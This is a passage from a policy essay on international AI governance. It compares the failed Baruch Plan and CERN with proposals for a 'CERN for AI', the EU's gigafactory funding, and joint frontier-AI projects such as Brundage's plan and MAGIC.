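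A third explanation is distrust, which was growing as the talks began. In February and March 1946 a Soviet spy ring came to light, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past an agreed deadline, and Winston Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. There may have been a better moment in 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the bomb and begin talks before anyone had used it. Bohr left their meeting thinking he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

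American domestic politics also played a part. Truman picked Baruch largely because conservatives and Congress found him acceptable, but soon regretted the choice. At the same time, Congress was deciding whether soldiers or civilians should run the American atomic programme, and that debate became entangled with the one over international control. The historian Barton Bernstein found that American scientists put far more effort into winning civilian control at home than into analysing the plans for international control.

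Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure had enough causes to be likely even without some of them. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan, and think only a much bigger change could have, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength between the two rivals.

Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock, who disagrees with them about Baruch's motives and argues in *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010) that Baruch designed his plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch wanted personal credit, less risk for the United States and more freedom for private industry, and would have taken a deal that required no real American compromise. The disagreement matters because if Baruch meant the Soviet Union to refuse, its refusal is poor evidence of how Stalin would have answered a sincere offer.

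Holloway's evidence also complicates the case against Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe say he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, yet he approved the inspection clause in November. In his Wilson Center article, Holloway argues that it made sense for Stalin to offer a coherent alternative while building his bomb, to deny the Americans any political advantage from their monopoly. He does not treat the approval as a change of heart. The Soviet cables show that Stalin paid close attention to the talks, but not that he wanted them to succeed.

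### How far the comparison with AI holds

In 1946, as now, one country was ahead in a fast-moving technology with both peaceful and military uses. Secrecy made it hard for governments to judge each other's progress. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move as science advanced, so they wanted the Authority to do its own research and keep redrawing that line. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to AI, because a new training method can quickly make an old limit useless.

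The American government owned its bombs and the plants that made them, so it could offer to hand them over, but private companies own the leading AI models. A president who wanted to give those models to an international authority would first have to take control of them. AI is also used throughout the economy, whereas there was hardly any civilian nuclear industry to disrupt in 1946. A uranium mine outside the Authority would have been a clear warning, but inspectors looking for forbidden AI projects would have to pick them out from the many data centres doing ordinary work.

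The nearest equivalent to uranium ore in AI is advanced chips. They are easier to control in one respect, because their production depends on ASML's machines. But improved algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, while better software does not similarly reduce the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Even uranium was easier for the Soviet Union to obtain than the Americans had expected.

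Software is also easy to copy. Baruch thought a country that seized a plant would need up to a year to make a bomb, giving the others some time to respond. A government that seized a data centre holding a finished AI model could start using the model at once and copy it to other sites. Spreading an AI authority's data centres across several countries might therefore give every host an easy route to breakout.

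Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, together with the memory of a terrible war, made radical proposals seem reasonable when the consultants wrote their report. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and the evidence that people could lose control of it still comes largely from theory and experiments. A lead in AI may also be harder to give up than a lead in nuclear weapons. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

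Some of the differences make agreement easier. The United States and China know far more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought in 2021 that the great powers' interests clashed less than in 1946, though four years of chip export controls have made this harder to believe.

### What an untried plan can show

The Baruch Plan failed in negotiations, before an Authority existed, so its failure is evidence about whether two particular rivals would agree to such a body in 1946. It doesn't show whether the Authority's surveyors would have found a secret mine, whether scientists from rival countries would have worked together or spied on each other, or whether other states would have punished a great power. We do know more about denaturing, because engineers have studied it since, and the consultants' hopes for it look mistaken.

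People have drawn lessons from the plan anyway. In 1972 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* recommended studying why it failed before the next round of nuclear talks with the Soviet Union. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) tentatively suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and calls for AI agreements that make it easier for them to give it up. Both lessons fit the history, but many others would too, because there is only one case. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore recommend learning more from how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions than from how the episode ended.

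The creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and the later Non-Proliferation Treaty do not settle the question in favour of partial measures, because conditions had changed. Both rivals had the bomb by then, so neither had to give up a monopoly or accept permanent inferiority, and the new agreements required much less of them than the Baruch Plan would have. The agreements also came too late to prevent the arms race that the Authority was supposed to stop. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

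## CERN, and what a "CERN for AI" could mean

Eight years after the Baruch Plan, twelve European states agreed to pool some of their nuclear research, in an area with no obvious military use. The laboratory they founded near Geneva, CERN (the European Organization for Nuclear Research), is still running. Since 2017, people have used its name for AI proposals that range from a computing centre for academics to a single world project to build the most advanced systems. CERN is a good precedent for only some of these proposals.

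### Why European states built a laboratory together

After the Second World War, Europe was losing physicists to the United States, which could afford large particle accelerators, machines that speed up particles and smash them together. Edoardo Amaldi, a leading Italian physicist, turned down a chair in Chicago in 1946 because he disliked the secrecy that military interest had brought to American research. He came to believe that only a very large project would keep his colleagues in Europe, and no European country could pay for one alone. Governments had broader reasons. According to Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens in *The European Commission is playing with words*, published in Science|Business, CERN's founding states wanted to master nuclear physics to rebuild their economies and avoid depending on others.

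The plan gained momentum in June 1950, when the American Nobel laureate Isidor Rabi proposed a resolution asking UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, to help set up regional research laboratories. Amaldi and Pierre Auger, UNESCO's head of science, then toured Europe to persuade governments and sceptical physicists. Eleven states signed a provisional agreement in 1952. Britain joined them in signing the final convention, which took effect in 1954.

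In an informal history, Konrad Seifert thinks that Rabi, an American, helped Europe build a competitor because he saw a chance to stabilise Western Europe and bring West Germany back into it. A laboratory with accelerators but no reactors would also draw European physicists away from work that could lead to bombs, and Seifert guesses that this delayed French nuclear weapons by two to ten years. He calls his account a patchwork of inferences, so the motives are uncertain and the delay even more so. But a nuclear power could clearly support such a laboratory at little risk to itself.

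Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union became a member of CERN. It brought together smaller powers that wanted to keep up with those two, so its success does not show that the leading rivals in a technology would share it. CERN is a closer precedent for cooperation among bridge powers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cites both CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus for that purpose.

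### How CERN works

The CERN Convention limits the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and rules out work for military purposes. It also requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2024) argues that the focus on pure science has spared CERN quarrels over issues such as how to share revenue.

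Each member state sends two delegates to CERN's governing Council, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has only one vote. As Chatham House, a London think tank, explains, the Council can decide by simple majority, though it usually reaches a consensus. Contributions depend mainly on each country's average national income over the previous three years. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has one vote, the same as Estonia. CERN does not promise to spend a country's contribution in that country, and it lets members that fall behind pay later.

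CERN had 23 member states in 2024, all European except Israel, and Estonia and Slovenia have joined since. Its budget is well over a billion Swiss francs a year.

The Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Chatham House counts the suspension as a strength, because the members could protect the organisation from the actions of one state. It also shows that CERN's ban on military work did not keep international conflict out of the laboratory.

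### Why it lasted

CERN's members all needed the same machine, and a country that built only a tenth of one would have gained nothing. Several members therefore closed their national physics laboratories and sent the money and staff to CERN. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, over about a decade. The United States tried to build an even larger collider by itself, but Congress abandoned it in the early 1990s. CERN was by then planning a similar machine at nearly an eighth of the price, partly because it could reuse an existing tunnel.

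CERN's results also had little commercial value, so members had little reason to hide their best ideas or fight over patents. Nobody could sell the Higgs boson, for example, a particle that CERN discovered in 2012. The main exception is the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN in 1989 and which CERN made free for everyone in 1993. Nobody had planned it or knew how valuable it would become. If the members had known, they might have spent years arguing over who should own it.

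No private company was ahead of CERN. The few places where physicists could work with the most powerful accelerators were all public, and CERN did not need anyone's permission to study protons.

The founders also had a lot in common. According to the laboratory's magazine, CERN Courier, they were mostly Western Europeans from a single scientific field, and included Nobel laureates who could get help from diplomats. The magazine expects new global organisations to have a harder time, because they will have to include a much wider range of countries and may fall under the influence of multinational companies.

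### How the name came to AI

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed a CERN for AI at a 2017 summit in Geneva, according to GCSP, a security-policy centre in the city. He thought AI research was stuck, and in a New York Times essay that July he suggested an international mission to teach machines to read. Companies have since built systems that read very well without such a mission. In October 2023 Marcus still favoured a CERN, but for AI safety.

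Others had already used the name for their own purposes. CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, has used the label since 2018, according to its page *CERN for AI*. Hoos, one of the best-known supporters of the European version, has called it a "beacon" that would attract talent from around the world. Ian Hogarth, who chairs Britain's AI Safety Institute, wanted an international institution where researchers could work on AI in a controlled, central place without a profit motive.

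*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes two possible organisations that are easily confused because either could be called a "CERN for AI". A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to advanced AI, while an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to make it safe. The Future of Life Institute (2024) went further and proposed carrying out all frontier training runs in a single facility and having an inspection agency supervise the release of the resulting models. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, also wants to merge the frontier projects into one. In Brussels, the name means something different. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* takes up a promise by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to pool Europe's resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN" so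 that Europe could catch up.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, connects the idea with the arrival of AGI. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if all the other companies agreed to it. He replied, "I think so," and added that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating scientifically as AGI came close (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). Unlike Marcus's original mission and the European plan, this would require competitors to stop competing.

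The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". They fall into roughly four groups, which resemble CERN in different ways.

| Kind of "CERN for AI" | What it would do | Where it resembles CERN | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public alternative to the companies | Develop AI as a public good | Public money, shared results | Private rivals are far ahead |
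| International safety institute | Test models and study their risks | Independent experts from many countries | It depends on models that others own |
| European computing effort | Give Europe's researchers and companies more compute | Shared equipment | It has a commercial aim |
| Joint project | Build frontier models in one place | Members merge their efforts | It would probably need secrecy |

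Proposals within the same group can still differ on whether to build one large site, link existing laboratories in a network or just share the funding.

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) finds the same confusion. It sorts earlier visions into five organisational concepts and proposes comparing them using Porter's five forces, a method companies use to judge their competitive position. A company using it looks at how hard its rivals compete, how easily new ones could appear, whether customers could switch to a different kind of product, and how much power its suppliers and customers have over it. RAND would ask the same questions about each concept to estimate how valuable the organisation could be and what would stand in its way.

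The questions are useful because the answers differ for each kind of institution. A public laboratory that built frontier models would start behind rich competitors and depend heavily on Nvidia for chips. Its customers could instead download a good Chinese model for free. A safety institute would have few competitors, but its most important suppliers would be the AI companies, which could refuse to hand over their models. A computing centre for academics would have the easiest start, since university researchers are short of chips.

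However, Porter's method was designed to show whether a business can prosper, and a multinational laboratory could prosper while making AI more dangerous. American and Chinese developers might speed up if a new public laboratory became a serious competitor. Governments would have to judge the laboratory's effect on the race separately.

### How well the comparison holds

AI research also needs expensive equipment, but that equipment is much easier to divide. A data centre consists of thousands of similar chips, so a country with a modest budget can buy some and do useful research by itself. Chatham House points out that a shared AI centre could therefore grow much faster than a collider. But countries also have less reason to share one. Only the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of chips at once, pose the problem that CERN solved.

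Those runs cost far more than CERN does. Microsoft's AI spending in 2025 alone was dozens of times CERN's annual budget. Chips also become outdated within a few years, whereas the Large Hadron Collider has been running since 2008, so a laboratory would have to keep buying new chips to stay at the frontier. A CERN-sized budget would not come close to matching the leading companies, but it could still do some good by paying for something like the American national AI research resource that Frazier describes. That plan had a proposed budget of $2.6 billion and would have served about 19,000 users.

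The ban on military work would be harder to keep. Frazier notes that particle collisions offer little or no path to a weapon, whereas governments already see AI as part of their defence. A CERN for AI could refuse military contracts, but it could not stop its members from using its published methods in their armed forces. Governments would also hesitate to share their best people and data. American law keeps even citizens of Japan, an ally, out of sensitive research that the American government sponsors.

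Money could also divide the members. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* proposes that the laboratory sell some of its models and pay dividends to its members. This might help cover the cost, but it would create the arguments over revenue that CERN avoided.

A duty to publish like CERN's could be dangerous for a laboratory that builds the most capable AI. If the laboratory released a model that could help terrorists or hackers, it could not take the model back. If it released only the method, rivals outside the project could use it to catch up. Brundage therefore wants his merged project to be highly secure. A laboratory that studies safety could publish much more, though it might still have to keep unfixed weaknesses secret.

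Unlike CERN, a safety institute would need to study systems that belong to private companies. Chatham House thinks it would need privileged access to the models, the data behind them and details of their design. The companies have promised some researchers access, but can decide how much to give. Even if they published everything they learned about safety, outsiders would learn it later. The institute might also struggle to hire good people, since many researchers want to work with the best systems. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* also suggests that safety researchers might do more good inside the companies than in a separate institute.

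Governments could solve part of this problem by making access compulsory. Chatham House mentions the aerospace industry, where companies must share information to meet safety requirements. But most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so such a law would be most effective in the two countries with the most to lose from giving away secrets.

The Council's voting rule would be difficult to copy in a joint AI project. It works at CERN partly because a country that loses a vote about a collider is no less safe afterwards. The United States, with its large lead in computing power, would be very unlikely to accept having only as many votes as Slovenia on whether to train a superintelligence. Giving more votes to members that pay more, as the International Monetary Fund does, might satisfy the United States, but it would give other countries less reason to join.

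Frazier concludes that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work in practice. He prefers something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose experts periodically review the research and agree on what it shows. A panel would be cheaper and would suit a field whose researchers are spread around the world. But it would have no models or chips of its own, so it could only assess what others had discovered and were willing to share.

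### What defenders mean by the name

Supporters of a CERN for AI can accept most of these differences, because few want an exact copy of the laboratory. Hoos and Irgens emphasize that twelve countries pooled their resources to create what none could have created alone, and committed to it by treaty. Von der Leyen also refers to pooling resources. Others use the name mainly to mean that the work should be civilian and benefit everyone.

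This defence is reasonable, because CERN has already served as a model for organisations in molecular biology and astronomy, neither of which uses particle colliders. But both fields are closer to particle physics than AI is, because most of their basic research has little immediate military value. The defence is stronger for a laboratory that does open, publicly funded research than for one that would sell products or keep secrets.

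If "CERN for AI" means only pooled resources and a civilian purpose, though, it leaves open who would take part and what private developers could still do. Darryl Wright, in a project for a course on AI governance, warns that the comparison can make people wrongly think they know how to set up such an organisation. CERN's success makes the AI version sound tested, even when the proposal drops the rules that helped CERN succeed.

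### Whether the idea is a distraction

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks think a CERN for AI is a distraction. They argue that it would most likely be a new public laboratory two or three generations behind the leading companies, which would add another developer without slowing the others down. They also argue that a safety institute without enforcement powers would not change the companies' incentives. In their view, a pause combined with a merger of all the leading laboratories would help most, but the companies are too competitive to agree to that. These critics instead want governments to agree on "red lines", things that no AI developer may do, and then set up an inspection agency like the IAEA to enforce them.

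The criticism is strongest against a catch-up laboratory that its supporters present as a safety measure. Such a laboratory might still be worth building for economic reasons or to make Europe less dependent on American companies, but those benefits are separate from safety, and voters should know which they are paying for.

The critics' argument is weaker when applied to safety research. It assumes that the main obstacle is a lack of political will and enforcement, and that governments already know enough to act. But a red line is hard to enforce without a reliable test of whether a system has crossed it. Inspectors who do no research may also fall behind a fast-changing field, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report warned about nuclear inspectors. A research institute could develop the tests while diplomats negotiate.

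Not all useful research needs a giant laboratory. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an institute with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year, and contrasts it with plans for a CERN for AI that would cost billions. The institute would be modeled on RAND's work on nuclear strategy in the early Cold War, which helped produce ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack). But that work took RAND and its affiliates about 15 years. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years could reasonably say that research on that schedule would come too late.

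The critics' own plan, a treaty that sets red lines, is not clearly more feasible than a joint project. To cover the most dangerous work, it would need the consent of the United States and China, and inspectors would have to enter both countries' data centres. The treaty would require less change in one respect, because companies could remain separate and keep their ordinary business. But if neither government will accept inspectors, it would fail for much the same reason as a merger of the companies, while a safety institute founded by other countries could still go ahead.

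## The European Union's version: a laboratory to catch up

Of the many versions of a CERN for AI, only the European Union's has reached government budgets. It started as a plan to help scientists use AI, and later proposals expanded it into a laboratory that could rival OpenAI. By late 2026, most of the public money on offer was for data centres.

### From a science institute to a frontier laboratory

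In April 2024 the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors recommended a European institute for AI in science. The institute would link existing research centres instead of building one campus. It would give scientists computing power, good datasets and training, and would not need to build the world's best model to do so.

Three months later Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council, which would pool resources as CERN does and help make Europe a global leader in AI. She gave no budget, and it was unclear whether the council would run a laboratory or hand out grants.

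The fullest design came from outside the Commission. The International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposed a laboratory that would build its own frontier models, at a cost of €30 to 35 billion over three years. Its main aim would be to make AI trustworthy. CFG considers this an unsolved scientific problem and argues that regulation alone cannot solve it and that Europe should not leave it to foreign companies. The laboratory would try several approaches at once. Its researchers would work at a single site, and its chips would be housed at one to five others.

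*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for CFG, sets out how the laboratory would run. The design borrows from ARPA, the American defence research agency known for giving programme managers unusual freedom to choose projects. Programme directors would work openly with universities and companies, and in-house teams would do the work that needed more security. Member countries would have final control through a board of representatives. Two boards of independent experts would advise them, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling up and deploying its models.

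Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a separate body that the EU can create to carry out its research programmes, usually with governments and companies as partners. EuroHPC, which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, is one example. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union already lets the EU create such bodies, so unlike CERN, the laboratory would not need a new treaty. CERN belongs to the states that signed its treaty, whereas a Joint Undertaking is an EU body that other countries can join only on the EU's terms.

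### What €30 to 35 billion would buy

CFG's budget is €10–12 billion a year, several times CERN's. Amazon alone planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Fortune reported in July. That is more than 15 times CFG's annual budget. Tom's Hardware put the combined 2026 plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, up 77% in a year. Together, the four companies would spend CFG's three-year budget in about three weeks.

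This comparison exaggerates Europe's disadvantage, because much of the American money pays for warehouses, cloud services and chips that run finished models for customers. A laboratory could do without most of that. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, so the budget CFG proposed could have paid for a serious competitor at the time. Costs have risen steeply since, and the same budget would now buy a much smaller share of the world's AI computing power.

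Europe would also start from far behind. In 2024 the EU's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips between them, mostly of an older generation, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of the year. CFG estimated the difference in computing power to be roughly 100-fold.

Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the richest developer will not necessarily win. They wrote in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised its American rivals with a strong model built on modest resources, and they expected new training methods to give latecomers a chance. Chinese developers have since partly supported this view by staying within a year of the frontier with far fewer chips, but they have not taken the lead, and some of their progress came from distilling American models. A European laboratory that relied on distillation would depend on the companies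 it was meant to replace.

### Money promised, committed and spent

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. It included €20 billion for four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", and Hoos and Irgens accused it of playing with words. Their criticism was fair because a gigafactory rents out computing power as a business, whereas CFG's laboratory would employ scientists on a shared research programme.

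Two smaller schemes took on the research. The promised council became RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), a virtual institute close to what the scientific advisers had wanted. It began as a pilot in November 2025. The other scheme, the Frontier AI Initiative, is supposed to bring Europe's leading developers together to build more capable models. It is associated with a competition called the "frontier AI grand challenge", which the Commission listed among its achievements in April 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*.

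| | Promised or proposed | Committed | Spent by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG's laboratory | €30–35 billion over three years, proposed by CFG | Nothing | Nothing |
| Gigafactories | Up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money | €1 billion from the EU, which states must at least match | Nothing on computing time, since no site is running |
| RAISE | A council to pool Europe's AI research | €107 million for the pilot | At most the pilot's money |
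| Frontier AI Initiative | More capable European models | Support for a competition | No shared laboratory |

The tender for the gigafactories opened on 30 July 2026, more than six months late. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, up to four smaller sites can each get €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million in a second. Up to three larger sites can each get €200 million and then €800 million. The EU would therefore spend up to €1 billion in the first phase and up to €4 billion in the second.

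Only the first billion is committed. The other four depend on an EU budget for the years after 2027, which governments have not yet adopted, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). With matching money from member states, the two phases add up to the €10 billion in public money the Commission advertises. e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* describes this as half the support originally planned, but early accounts of the €20 billion did not clearly separate public money from private.

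Even the committed billion will not pay for construction, because the EU and the participating states will buy computing time once a site is running, and private investors have to build it first. The EU will pay at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, so the total public share would be 34% if the states match that. According to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, industry experts complained that this leaves out the buildings, network connections, staff and electricity.

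Some sites will also be smaller than the ones von der Leyen described in Paris. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, reports at least 100,000 chips for each site, but Agence Europe reports that the smaller sites need only 25,000 at first and 75,000 later.

The first deadline for bids was 12 November. In October the Commission moved it to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This proves little, since companies often bid at the last moment. More revealingly, on 5 November the organisers gave bidders for the smaller sites until February 2027 because some governments had not finished approving their share of the money, according to the EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). They initially kept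 the 3 December deadline for the larger sites, but El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that they later moved it to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare.

Several groups still plan to bid, including one led by the Spanish telephone company Telefónica and another with Telia and Nokia. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but is wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

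The companies' biggest worry is a lack of customers. Few European companies train large models, and the best known of them, Mistral, is building its own data centres in Sweden and near Paris, according to Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. The experts cited by Fakti.bg also object to a requirement that sites split their capacity equally between training models and running them. They estimate that about 30% of current demand is for training and 70% for running.

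To make the sites profitable, the tender lets large American cloud companies sign up as early customers, and the services they sell from the sites may not have to meet the gigafactories' rules on European control. The chips will mostly be American too. European taxpayers could therefore help finance data centres for the companies the EU wants to depend on less. Open Future notes that bidders must show how they would attract more European customers over time, but their plans will work only if those customers appear.

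The Commission has lowered its ambitions for frontier AI. In September 2025 von der Leyen called European AI essential to the continent's independence. A year later she said that Europe could get the most value from frontier technology without developing it, according to Soares and Jahangir's *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (2026). On 30 November her envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented a plan focused on six sectors, including health care, manufacturing and robotics. The plan still aims for Europe to have 15% of the world's computing power by 2030, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri*.

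Snabe gives Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). The gigafactories may open too late. Winners have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to start operating, so a site that signed in mid-2027 might not open until the end of 2028, about half a year after Snabe's 18 months run out.

### Who is left out

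Switzerland hosts CERN and helped found it, but the Commission said that the EU's CERN for AI did not include Switzerland by default. Countries outside the EU normally join its research programmes through association agreements, which disputes over other matters can hold up. Switzerland lost full access to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, in 2021 after it broke off talks on its wider relations with the EU. It did not sign an agreement restoring its access until November 2025. Britain spent three years outside the programme, partly because of a dispute over Northern Ireland.

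Leaving out such countries would weaken a European laboratory. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and Swiss universities used it to train an open model, Apertus. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore want Britain, Switzerland and Canada to join alongside EU members at the start. Other countries could join later, in tiers designed to protect sensitive technology.

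Only 18 of the EU's 27 members have agreed to buy computing time from the gigafactories, and the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, is not among them. The EuroHPC JU explained before the tender that a government that pledges money for a site in its own country owes nothing if that site is not selected, though it may choose to support another. CERN's members, by contrast, pay their share wherever the laboratory spends it.

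The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published in November 2025, addresses bridge powers in general, so a joint project need not be limited to EU members. France and Germany could work with Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, which would give this group a bargaining advantage the EU lacks. But the group would have no common budget or legal system, and the United States could pressure its members one by one, since most rely on American military protection.

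The Oxford blueprint cites both CERN and Airbus, and Airbus is the better precedent for catching up. It began in 1970 as a mainly French and German venture to compete with the American companies that dominated the market. It succeeded, but it needed government support and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. A European AI company would have much less time to recover from a slow start, because an AI model can be out of date within a year, while an airliner can sell for decades.

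### Whether another developer would make the race safer

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a new competitor can increase the danger. When capability matters moderately (μ = 1) and nobody knows who is ahead, adding a third team to a race between two raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% if the teams are fully hostile. If enmity is instead no more than a third of its maximum, all three teams take full precautions and the newcomer adds no danger. Europe and the United States are allies, which should keep enmity between them low, but a European laboratory would also be competing with China.

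The model assumes that the new team is as likely to be strong as the others, but a European laboratory would not be for years. While it was far behind, American companies would have little reason to speed up because of it. The danger would grow as it approached the frontier, because governments that had paid for it to catch up might not want to delay an AI model for safety tests.

Supporters can answer that a public laboratory would be freer to slow down, because it would have no investors demanding quick profits. It could also share safety methods with other developers. CFG's proposed safeguards would help, but its plan also includes private funding and licence income, so the laboratory would still face some commercial pressure.

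A laboratory could also give Europe more influence over how others develop AI. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that Europe needs enough technical depth to sustain its advantages in applying AI, but does not need to win the race to build ever larger models. Experts who had trained large models would be better at judging other developers' safety claims. But the EU already has some influence through its large market and its AI law, and ASML gives the Dutch government a say over who can make advanced chips. A frontier model would have to add enough to this influence to justify its cost and the risk of more competition.

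A European laboratory could avoid much of that risk by promising never to train a model more capable than the best one already on sale. Its researchers could still study many of the problems of controlling AI, since a model half a year behind the frontier probably has them too. But governments might be reluctant to spend €30 billion on a laboratory that had promised not to take the lead.

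## One joint project for the most advanced AI, and the Intelsat precedent

A European laboratory would add another developer to the race. Supporters of a joint project would rather merge the leading developers. They hope that a project with no close rival could stop whenever something looked unsafe. But the companies and the country now in the lead would have to share it. The best evidence that a leader might do so is Intelsat, a satellite network from the 1960s.

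### Brundage's plan

Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, imagines a small group of countries and companies that pools its resources for civilian AI and grows until it leads the field. He calls this the "5-4-5 plan", after the top levels of three scales. The group would first reach level 5 in protecting its models from theft, then level 4 in safety, then level 5 in capability, and finally share the benefits around the world.

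Security comes first because a reckless outsider could steal the combined result if the members pooled their best methods before they could protect them. The members would develop chips that are hard to tamper with and build huge, well-guarded data centres. The US National Security Agency might regularly try to break in to test their defences. Brundage would also try splitting up the project's technical secrets so that no single leaker could give them all away. He doesn't want the project itself to be secret, since rivals might mistake a secret security programme for an attempt to race ahead.

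In the second step, companies would let their competitors' experts search their models for faults, and outside scientists could study how the best models work without getting copies of them. After a public debate, the members would also agree on how much danger to accept, such as Brundage's example of a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for each new level of capability. Nobody knows how to measure such a small risk for AI.

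Only then would the members combine their chips, engineers and methods to build AI far beyond human ability. Brundage expects this to speed up progress, because no company has most of the world's AI chips and each knows things that the others don't. He considers this the most dangerous step, so he wants a safety plan in place beforehand. But his proposal does not freeze AI development during the first two steps, so if level 5 security takes years, the companies may reach dangerous capabilities before they have it.

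The project could distribute its benefits by publishing scientific discoveries, offering remote access to its best models and placing weaker ones in secure data centres abroad. Brundage leaves open who would own and sell the inventions.

He suggests starting small. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Members could also sign pledges that bind them only once enough others have signed. This would help in a stag hunt, but not if a company could gain more by staying out while its competitors slowed down.

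Brundage wants the United States to lead from the beginning and thinks the members cannot put off deciding what to do about China for long. If China stayed outside, he expects the project would stay ahead of it by drawing on more talent and using ideas from everywhere while releasing only some of its own. Intelligence services would watch for rival projects. He admits that the strength of these rivals would limit how long the project could pause.

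### MAGIC and the "Island"

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making rival projects illegal. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI above a certain size. Cloud companies in member countries would have to block larger training runs, and members would keep chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that did not comply.

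The suggested limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic calculations) per training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) puts the threshold for frontier AI a hundred times higher, at 10²⁶. MAGIC's limit would therefore stop a good deal of ordinary commercial development, although specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue. Members would lower the limit as better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power.

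MAGIC's researchers would start by trying to build models that they could prove safe and that were as capable as existing ones. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable models. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Brundage's project would eventually build superhuman AI if all went well, whereas MAGIC might never get past its first stage.

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that several independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. They would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though it would be harder to guard. They also see a conflict between including every country and keeping the research secret, so they propose letting all countries join the ban but limiting the most sensitive work to a few people.

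They do not discuss whether governments would agree to any of this. They cite the precedent of the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But chemical companies could sell substitutes, while a company that gave up frontier AI would have nothing as valuable to sell.

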